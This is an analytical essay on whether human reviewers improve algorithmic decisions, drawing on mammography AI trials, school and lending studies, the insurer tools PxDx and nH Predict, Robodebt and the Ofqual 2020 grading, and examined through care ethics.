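Breast screening offers better evidence than most of medicine, because researchers can follow women for years and find out who had cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, AI determined whether each scan went to one radiologist or two, and helped them detect cancers.

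Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got the all-clear. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The trial shows that a screening programme can find more cancers while reducing radiologists' reading workload, which fell by 44% according to Sánchez. Because radiologists took part in both groups, the trial cannot show what they added to the AI.

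A Spanish trial went further and let the AI clear some women without a human check. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, applied two strategies to the scans of 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read the scans as usual. In the other, the AI labelled low-risk scans normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3 and cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It also raised the number of women called back for further tests by 14.8%, more than the researchers had set as acceptable.

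OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 54 cancers were found only by the AI strategy and 24 only by the standard strategy. Eleven of those 24 were in the 19,917 scans that the AI had cleared on its own, and the other 13 were in scans that radiologists had read with the AI's help and passed.

The 11 cancers are a fair measure of what human reading added for low-risk women. To find them, radiologists had to read every low-risk woman's scan twice, or about 3,600 readings per cancer. They might do more good by spending that time on the roughly 220 extra women whom the AI strategy called back. But a programme that adopted the strategy would miss those 11 women's cancers without anyone having looked at their scans.

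In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a margin of error from 93% to 104%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Measured only by the number of cancers found, the two radiologists did little or no better than the AI.

### When radiologists overrule the AI

Radiologists seem to add more when deciding whom not to call back. In British breast screening, two people read each scan, and others arbitrate if the two disagree. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want to call the woman back. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took the records of 50,000 women from two London centres and replaced the second reader with AI. They then asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate. The scans were old, so the researchers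 already knew who had developed cancer in the following 39 months, and the readers' decisions affected nobody's treatment.

Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 65.4% of the 723 women who had cancer or later developed it, and 11.8% of the women without cancer. After arbitration, the figures were 49.2% and 3.2%. By these percentages, the arbitrators spared about 3,900 women without cancer an unnecessary recall, but also cleared about 117 of the 723, or one for every 33 they spared. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse a delayed diagnosis is than a frightening letter and perhaps a biopsy.

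The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged. In 80 of these cases, the original human readers had also missed the cancer. It was diagnosed between screenings in 28 women and at the next screening, about three years later, in 52. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted, on the previous scan, 20–30% of the cancers diagnosed between screenings.

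Some of the AI's correct alarms were correct by luck. Warren and colleagues could compare its marks with the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place, and in 24 it had marked only the cancer. The readers could not easily tell these cases apart, and Warren and colleagues think an AI that gave better explanations might help.

The readers also had an earlier scan to compare for three quarters of the 93 women, but for only half of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. When they had one, they said it influenced their decision about two thirds of the time. An earlier scan is the kind of extra knowledge that defenders of human judgement have in mind, but here it may have wrongly reassured some readers, perhaps because a slow-growing cancer looked much the same as before.

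### Children whom nobody referred

Teachers and parents can overlook a child's abilities even when they know the child well. Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, studied a large Florida school district that had relied on teachers and parents to refer children to its gifted programme. Black and Hispanic children made up 60% of the district's third graders but only 28% of those identified as gifted. Thirteen schools had no third graders identified as gifted.

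In 2005, the district began giving every second grader a short nonverbal test. Children with high scores could then take a full IQ test with a psychologist, and parents and teachers could still refer children. The standard for entering the programme stayed the same.

| Third graders identified as gifted | Before the test | After the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Poor children and English learners | 1.4% | 4.3% |
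| Black children | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Hispanic children | 2.1% | 5.7% |

Part of the rise may reflect an existing trend. After allowing for this, Card and Giuliano attribute 1.5 of the 2.2 percentage points in the first row to the test, and 2.5 of the 2.9 points in the second. Many of the newly identified children had IQs well above the minimum, so the adults had missed more than borderline cases. When the district ran short of money and dropped the test, the share of children identified as gifted fell back to its old level. *Detection of High Abilities* reports a similar result from a different sample, where testing everyone identified many more high-ability students, including girls, than nominations appear to.

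This is awkward for care ethics because people who know the child should have the advantage in attentiveness. Perhaps teachers noticed that a girl was quick but didn't think of her as gifted because she was still learning English. Her parents may not have known the programme existed.

The study does not show that software should replace teachers. The test was not AI, and people stayed in charge of what followed. A psychologist tested each child, and the final decision drew on input from parents and teachers. The programme also defined giftedness largely by IQ, so the first test was bound to predict success on the psychologist's test well. A gift for music or for settling quarrels would not have counted, even if a teacher had noticed it.

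### Four years of teachers' grades

American colleges often use a placement test to decide whether new students can start college-level courses or must first take remedial ones, which cost money but do not count towards a degree. Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez (2021), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, randomly assigned 12,544 students at community colleges in New York State to placement by the usual test or by an algorithm. The algorithm estimated each student's chance of getting at least a C in the college-level course, typically by combining her test score with facts such as her high school grades and the time since she left school.

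The algorithm changed 55% of English placements and 23% of mathematics placements, mostly to a higher level. Students it placed were 14 percentage points more likely to enrol in college-level English in their first term and 7 points more likely to pass it. The share of enrolled students who passed did not fall. Students whom only the algorithm would have admitted to the college-level course passed more often than those whom only the test would have admitted, by 12 points in English and 10 in mathematics. Students saved $150 on average.

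No adviser placed students in either group, so the experiment compares two formulas and does not show whether an adviser would have done better than the algorithm. But faculty at each college set the minimum chance of success required to enter the college-level course, and high school teachers unknowingly contributed through the grades they had given. Those grades were the judgements of many people who had each taught the student for months. The placement test explained less than 1% of the variation in who passed English, and high school grades typically explained another 10%. The algorithm was better than the test partly because it used more human judgement.

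The placement method explained only a small part of why students pass or fail. It placed 6% of students in a lower English course than the test would have, and 8% in a lower mathematics course. An adviser who talked to one of these students might learn, for example, that he had failed a year while his mother was dying. The experiment does not show how often such a conversation would lead to a better placement.

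### A lender with no loan officers

When Congress passed the main American fair lending laws about fifty years ago, people usually applied for loans in person, and a loan officer decided. Many suspected that officers used their discretion against women and racial minorities. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined an online platform whose software approves and prices personal loans with no human intervention.

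The study's premise was that a lender who prices risk accurately should earn about the same return from every group. If it earns more from one group, it has probably charged those borrowers too much for their risk. On 79,251 loans made in 2019, the annual return was 9.1% from women and 8.3% from men. It was 7.7% from Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% from white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but this does not explain the gaps, because men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups yet yielded lower returns.

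The lender did not disclose its risk scores, so the researchers built a model from the same data. This model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Removing the human therefore did not remove errors that differed between groups, although one of these errors favoured Black borrowers, who have often faced discrimination. The researchers could correct the errors by giving the model each borrower's race and gender, but American law forbids lenders from doing so.

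An underwriter would have had little chance of spotting the problem. Suppose the model puts a woman's risk of default at 10% when it is really 9%. Nothing in her file shows the error, which emerges only when someone compares thousands of loans. The person who could help her is an auditor who makes that comparison without ever meeting her.

The audit does not show whether loan officers would have been fairer, because it did not include any. It also measured profit only on loans the platform made, leaving out the applications it refused. Human and algorithmic lenders are generally hard to compare because outsiders rarely see everything a lender knew. Coots and colleagues explain that a gap in interest rates may reflect differences in risk, and that adjusting for only some of those differences can make discrimination look larger or smaller than it is.

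### How good does a reviewer have to be?

Simple arithmetic helps explain these results. Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer changes ten of them. Each change either corrects a mistake or creates one. If six of her changes are right and four are wrong, the total rises to 87, but if the split is reversed, it falls to 83. If she picked the ten at random, she would on average correct 1.5 mistakes and create 8.5, leaving 78 decisions right.

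She therefore has to be right in more than half of the cases she changes. Because the model is wrong in only 15% of all cases, she has to find cases where it is wrong more than three times as often as usual. If a new version of the model gets 95% of decisions right, that rises to more than ten times as often. So a reviewer who improved decisions last year may make them worse this year with the same skill. The threshold changes when one kind of mistake is more serious than the other. A radiologist who cancels recalls has to be right far more than half the time, because missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman.

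Reviewers have the best chance of improving on a model when they have information it lacks. An underwriter may learn from a phone call, for example, that an applicant starts a new job on Monday. But if such facts often matter, the lender can ask every applicant for them and add the answers to the model's inputs, leaving reviewers with the unusual cases.

Letting people depart from an algorithm's advice also allows prejudice to affect decisions. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider officials at an employment service who can override an algorithm's recommendations about which job seekers should get training. An official may deliberately use facts that the algorithm lacks, or be swayed by race or gender without realising it. In an experiment on a standard dataset, the researchers found that a reviewer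 can greatly affect the result even if she may change only a limited number of recommendations.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 training places, and the algorithm picks 50 women and 50 men because the service wants equal numbers. Officials then give 25 of the women's places to men they consider more serious about finding work. This changes only 50 of the 1,000 recommendations, or 5%, but halves the number of women selected. Each official may have changed just one or two cases, with a sensible reason for each.

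People are also inconsistent. Sánchez notes that clinicians become less vigilant when tired, interrupted or overloaded, while software gives the same output for the same input. That output can be consistently bad, however. When outside researchers tested a sepsis model that hospitals were already using, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without sepsis only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A nurse who looks at the patient has plenty to add to such a model, provided she does not trust it too much. Sánchez cites smaller studies in which clinicians became much less accurate when the AI was wrong, and in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained to use AI critically.

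### If the human makes the decision worse

A care ethicist can ask what researchers count as a good decision. Bergman and colleagues counted a C in the first course as a success, and the lender in the audit cared about its return. A borrower who keeps up her payments by leaving the heating off counts as a success by the lender's measure. Even the Swedish breast screening trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, which means finding growths that would never have harmed the woman. Part of the AI's advantage in Spain came from finding 35% more carcinomas in situ, very early growths that do not always become dangerous. A doctor who talks to the patient may be better than the AI at helping her decide what to do about such a growth.

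The reply that the measures are too narrow has limits. A woman with an invasive tumour wants the hospital to find it, so measuring whether it does is not too narrow. Where a measure is too narrow, defenders of human involvement still have to show that people do better on whatever it leaves out. An underwriter who never asks about the heating does no better than the model in that respect, and may be worse at predicting repayment.

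Tronto has a better reply, because she counts competence as part of care. If a radiologist's second look at low-risk scans does more harm than good, then by insisting on it she puts her own role ahead of her patients' needs and fails to care for them. On this view, care ethics can require a person to leave a decision to the model and do something else for the patient.

Some evidence suggests that dividing the work between people and AI helps. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together did better, relative to the better of the two alone, when they handled different parts of a task. The finding is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis included just three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance. But it fits what care ethicists want people to do. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye damage, with no specialist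 checking the images. The software detected 87.2% of those with eye damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, so it wrongly cleared about one affected patient in eight. A nurse could not have read the images more accurately, but she could tell every patient to come back if their sight changed, and phone those who missed their next appointment.

The case is harder when the human's part cannot be separated from the decision and makes it less accurate. Suppose a doctor's involvement reduces the share of correct diagnoses from 92% to 90%. Two more patients in every hundred would be misdiagnosed so that all hundred could have a doctor decide. Some patients might accept this for themselves if they knew the figures. A hospital that respects them could let them, unless their choice also affects others, as it would on the referral list at Mussie's clinic. The hospital should not use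 the value of the relationship to justify making that choice for everyone, because the two additional patients who are misdiagnosed get little from the relationship. A school can accept more mistakes in comments on homework, where a student can respond the next day and a teacher who has read the work learns what the student needs.

Care ethicists could also argue that people need to keep making decisions so that they can take over when the software fails. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After they began using AI routinely, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma without its help fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may explain the drop. If the AI was responsible, a hospital might set aside some days for doctors to practise without it. In a randomised trial,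 however, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. At that rate, about 14 of every hundred patients examined on a practice day would leave with a growth that AI would have helped the doctor find. The hospital should at least tell patients beforehand and let them choose another day.

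## What human reviewers do in systems already in use

Radiologists in a trial have time to look at each scan, but a reviewer at an insurance company or a government office may have only a few seconds, a target to meet or no power to change the result. Her contribution therefore depends on how her employer has arranged the work, and four of Tronto's elements of care provide questions about these arrangements.

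| Element | Question about the reviewer |
| --- | --- |
| Attentiveness | Can she learn facts that are not in the file? |
| Responsibility | Is she named, and can she overrule the model? |
| Competence | Does she have the skill and the time to judge the case? |
| Responsiveness | Can the person affected answer back, and will someone change the decision if he is right? |

No single reviewer controls Tronto's fifth element, solidarity.

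### A hundred hours of review

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, has for years used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It is essentially a list that matches tests and treatments with the illnesses for which Cigna will pay for them. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum that when a claim did not match, the computer flagged it and a company doctor signed the denial without opening the patient's file, usually in a batch with many others. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

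The doctors were qualified and their names appeared on the letters, but they had not seen the facts in the file or any outside it. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that his physician had ordered to check for vitamin D deficiency. The test showed that he had the deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer decided in van Terheyden's favour seven months after the test. The second doctor had apparently consulted the records and still gave a poor reason, so reading a patient's records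 does not guarantee good judgement.

PxDx saved money partly because proper reviews are expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna would have saved by denying them. A duty to review each claim properly can therefore help patients even if the reviewer notices nothing unusual about them, because it makes small denials unprofitable. It would also make insurers pay for some tests that patients did not need. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, said its purpose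 was to prevent unneeded or harmful care.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the reviews take place after patients receive it. The records show how fast the doctors worked, but not how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Finding that out would require a careful review of a random sample.

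Patients have sued Cigna over PxDx. A health plan in the case promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx complied. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge was assuming that the patients' account was true, as judges do when ruling on a motion to dismiss. He also found that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, which shows how hard it can be for patients to know how their claims were refused. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their argument for a class action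 by 29 October. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### Within one per cent of the prediction

UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool compares a patient who is still receiving care with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of rehabilitation the patient should need (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). Potter, a critic of health insurers, recounts the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

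The lawsuit led by his estate alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth denies this. The Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the tool is a guide to what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

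Both accounts could be partly true, because a tool that formally only advises can still determine decisions if managers punish staff who ignore it. According to internal documents that Potter cites from the news site STAT, the company set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average over many patients, a worker could keep one patient longer only by sending another home sooner. She might know from visiting a patient that he cannot yet climb his own stairs, and have the authority to extend his stay, but using it would count against her.

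News reports often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800. They might nearly all have been correct, if patients appealed only when the mistake was obvious, or they might have been wrong as often as the appealed ones. A reversal may also reflect evidence that the first reviewer didn't have.

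In 2019, UnitedHealth began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary that built it. A Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay then more than doubled. UnitedHealth started using the tool and the subsidiary's staff and procedures at the same time, so the rise does not show which of them caused it.

The lawsuit may produce better evidence. The surviving claims rest on plan documents that said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, its internal AI Review Board, and the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who made recommendations. It did not order the company to disclose the source code. The pay records may well be more useful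 than the code for finding out whether the reviewers could exercise judgement. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of employees had taken part in decisions to end coverage, which is a clear case of the problem of many hands.

The court has postponed the question of whether nH Predict decided anything. Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). By August 2026 the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that customers had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

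### What American law asks of the reviewer

*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning. State legislatures have responded by requiring a human to make or approve denials. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that four states passed such laws in 2025, and RISE's *AI health insurance laws* covers seven that set new rules in 2026. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* describes Washington's as perhaps the most comprehensive of the new rules.

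| State | In force from | What the law requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | Only a licensed health professional may refuse prior authorisation as medically unnecessary, after evaluating the patient's history, the provider's recommendation and individual circumstances (PYMNTS) |
| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | A licensed provider must review and approve each denial, and AI output never outranks clinical judgement (RISE) |
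| Illinois | 1 January 2028 | A human must review every decision to "downcode" a claim, that is, to pay for a cheaper service than the one billed (RISE) |

Arizona's law, as the Kansas researchers summarise it, requires a health care provider to review a claim independently before the insurer denies it. Requiring a licence alone would not have stopped PxDx, because Cigna's doctors were licensed. Washington's law also requires the reviewer to evaluate the patient's history, which a doctor cannot do without opening the file. A regulator could check fairly easily whether the reviewer had opened it. Cigna gave its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, and an insurer that counts cases could also record whether the reviewer opened each file and for how long.

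A law's coverage also depends on how it defines AI. David Cordani, Cigna's chief executive, told a congressional committee that AI is "never used for a denial", as KFF Health News reported. A list of approved tests may not count as AI, so a law that covered only AI might not apply to PxDx. Georgia's law avoids this problem by also covering "other software tools".

State laws also miss many patients. *Federal vs. state AI rules*, a Becker's article, reports that employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves are usually exempt from state insurance law under a federal statute, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA). ERISA requires a "full and fair" review but does not specify who or what must carry it out, and Monahan adds that it offers patients only limited remedies. The Medicare Rights Center points out that few federal rules deal specifically with AI in these decisions,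 though general duties to decide fairly and on time still apply. An executive order of December 2025 seeks to override most state regulation of AI, and the National Health Law Program warns in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* that it could weaken enforcement of the laws on denials. States have continued to regulate AI despite the order. Golvala (2026) reports in *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* that Connecticut announced rules for its own employees' health plans in September 2026.

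The federal government is also testing AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled people, should approve several services in advance (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). Officials say this can reduce fraud and contain costs, but doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous". Their complaints show that patients are waiting for answers, though not how often the system makes mistakes.

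### Loan officers who go round the system

German banks give their staff much more freedom. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a discussion with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors, a regulator and staff from the credit agency SCHUFA.

A bank's software combines a loan applicant's income, spending and credit score, and shows a green, yellow or red light. Front-desk staff should generally approve the loan if the light is green and reject it if it is red. If the light is yellow, the software has no clear recommendation, and a risk analyst reviews further evidence and can decide largely independently. The software follows fixed rules set by managers and does not use machine learning, although some staff who worked with it called it AI.

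Front-desk staff also help customers whose circumstances do not fit the standard form. One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a payment to leave his job shortly before retirement. The payment would easily cover the ten months until his pension started, but the software would record him as having no income. Another banker recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. The banker would never have expected to approve it, but an employee found their situation understandable, and the bank processed the loan by hand.

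Züger and colleagues propose "special case handling" as a distinct role for humans, and recommend that more systems refer uncertain cases to a person, as the yellow light does. These are different safeguards, because the software might calculate with high confidence that a man with a pension but no salary cannot repay, and show red. No analyst would then hear about his pension unless the person at the desk had asked. Online applicants may have nobody to ask them, and one banker complained that the online forms have no free text field for explanations.

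Discretion can also harm applicants. An adviser described colleagues who refuse a business customer because another firm in the same industry once defaulted. A researcher had heard a lender say it would reject an application that looked good on paper if the employee had a bad gut feeling. The applicant can hardly appeal against that feeling, because nobody has told him about it.

The interviews show that staff sometimes depart from the software's advice, but not whether these exceptions turn out well. The researchers did not compare the exceptions with other loans or interview borrowers, and bankers are likely to remember successes such as the retired couple who repaid. A bank could find out by checking, for every loan that staff approved by hand, whether the borrower repaid and whether they struggled to do so.

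### Debts without an investigator

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency removes most human checking. From 2015 until late 2019, the government looked for benefit overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies themselves, handling about 20,000 cases a year, and could ask employers for payslips. At its height, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

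If a recipient did not supply old payslips, the system divided the recipient's annual income equally among the 26 fortnights of the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting that she had no income in those months. The system would assume that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and demand back money she had received from January to June.

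An officer could have learned this from a short phone call to her. Instead, she had to prove that she did not owe the money, sometimes with documents from an employer that no longer existed. Early letters did not include the phone number of the team that handled the debts. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

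Robodebt is probably the clearest case for human involvement in decisions about financially vulnerable people, but it does not isolate the effect of removing humans, because the government also adopted a false assumption about income, moved the burden of proof to recipients and greatly increased the number of cases. Officers who merely confirmed the average would have sent the same letters. Having an attentive person inside the agency was not enough either. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials in 2017 that the scheme was wrong, but she did not have the power to stop it, and it continued for more than two years.

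### Teachers who could rank but not grade

When the government cancelled England's 2020 exams because of the pandemic, the regulator, Ofqual, asked schools for teachers' estimates of each student's grade in every subject and a ranking of the students from best to worst. For larger groups, a statistical model used the ranking but not the estimated grades. It calculated how many of each grade the school should get, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, with an adjustment for how well the students had done earlier. It then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

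If none of a college's chemistry students had recently achieved the top grade, its best student in 2020 would probably miss it too, however good she was. Her teacher knew her work and had ranked her first, but could not overrule the grading model. Only her school could appeal on her behalf, and she could not challenge her place in the ranking. Where a school entered five or fewer students for a subject, the teachers' grades stood, which tended to favour private schools with small classes.

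The model lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had submitted for A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places. The government published the model's grades but abandoned them four days later, after protests, and gave students their teachers' grades unless the model's were higher. The share of entries with an A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Students are unlikely to have improved that much in a year, so the teachers had probably been generous. The teachers' grades were better for the student in chemistry, but they also increased competition for university places and made it harder to compare her year's results with the previous year's.

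Nobody can know what the students would have scored in the exams they did not take, so the episode cannot establish whether the model or the teachers judged individuals more accurately. It does show that an institution can ask people what they know about a student and still leave them unable to correct an obvious mistake.

### A warning that may not help

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System uses information such as attendance, discipline and test scores to estimate how likely pupils are to graduate from high school on time. It gives the results to their schools, where teachers and counsellors decide what to do. They can talk to the pupil and don't have to accept the score, so in principle the arrangement does well on most of the questions about the reviewer.

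In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly a decade of data on an early warning system used in the state's schools. The system was good at sorting pupils by risk. To see whether its warnings helped pupils, the researchers compared those scoring just above and just below a risk threshold, who were likely to be otherwise similar. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out an effect of zero.

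They also argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently by looking only at pupils' surroundings, such as their school and district. If so, a counsellor in a struggling school learns little from a list of names and may need another counsellor more than the list.

Graduation records do not show what staff did after a warning. A counsellor may have visited the pupil's home or never opened the report. A weak average effect could therefore mean that the help failed or that nobody offered any. Researchers could learn more by recording what each school did, and by randomly giving some schools extra staff along with the warnings.

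### Why reviewers go along with the model

Automation bias, the usual explanation for weak human review, includes overlooking a problem because the system has not flagged it. But people can also distrust a system too much. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) describes studies in which participants relied too heavily on automated advice, and others in which they preferred human forecasts even when an algorithm's were more accurate. A manager who tells reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore replace too much trust with too little.

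Automation bias explains little of what reviewers did at the American insurers. Cigna's doctors did not need to trust PxDx, because they never looked at evidence that might have contradicted it. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, the staff who used it may have thought a prediction wrong and followed it to keep their jobs. Training on automation bias would have helped neither group. It might be more useful in German banks, where Züger and colleagues found that even experts sometimes greatly overestimated what the software could do.

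Employers also influence reviewers in less obvious ways. A bank that rewards a loan officer for the amount she lends encourages her to take risks, while one that rewards accurate forecasts encourages caution. Züger and colleagues also found that it matters how a bank treats mistakes. An analyst who fears serious consequences may be reluctant to depart from the software's recommendation. If she approves a loan against its advice and the borrower defaults, her mistake is visible, whereas nobody is likely to find out if she follows the advice and refuses someone who would have repaid.

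In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies also do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

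This objection is strong against relying on a signature but weaker against the adviser who asks about a pension, because she is gathering facts for the decision as well as checking the software. It also doesn't justify removing people without putting anything in their place. If Australia had followed Green's advice, somebody would have had to test income averaging on real cases before the first letter went out, and would probably have found the error.

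When a system fails, the nearest person, such as a nurse, may take the blame. Elish describes this person as a moral crumple zone. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, lost control. Much of the later discussion focused on their mistakes. A doctor whose name appears on 121,000 letters is in a similar position, though she is paid to sign them and could refuse. People can also blame a system for decisions that people made. Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils in August 2020 that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades, although officials had chosen the algorithm and ministers had asked them to keep grades from rising.

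Reviewing can be hard on staff even when nobody blames them. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "very frustrating" because the claims lacked even basic facts about the patient. Staff who do meet the person, like the practitioners in Mussie's account of relational displacement, may have to defend a result they would not have chosen. Asking them to care more without reducing their caseload gives them a duty they cannot fulfil. A doctor who spends ten minutes on each denial can review about 48 in an eight-hour day, so an insurer that wants this level of review has to hire enough doctors or deny fewer claims.

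### Practising judgement

Crafa and Scantamburlo think that procedures alone cannot make someone a good overseer. They point out that organisations add a human to use discretion, and then write instructions for her as if she were another algorithm. They draw on the historian Lorraine Daston's distinction between rules that people carry out mechanically and rules that serve as models, which people must adapt to the case. The German bankers who processed a loan by hand were treating the rules as models.

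To develop this ability, Crafa and Scantamburlo designed "moral exercises", inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions together. They tried the exercises in three pilots between June and December 2024, with a company, a group of AI researchers and a group of university students. Participants read about an AI system and wrote down the risk they thought most serious and one recommendation. Then they sat in a circle and each read their notes aloud without explaining them, while the others tried to write down exactly what they heard. Finally, each participant chose someone else's recommendation.

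The exercise resembles the listening that Noddings's carer begins with. It may help a team notice a risk that its most confident member has missed. But the participants discussed a scenario rather than reviewing real decisions, so the pilots cannot show whether the exercises improve anyone's reviewing. An insurer could test this by randomly assigning some of its reviewers to the exercises and having independent doctors re-examine a sample of both groups' denials. The insurer would first have to give the reviewers in both groups enough time to open the files.
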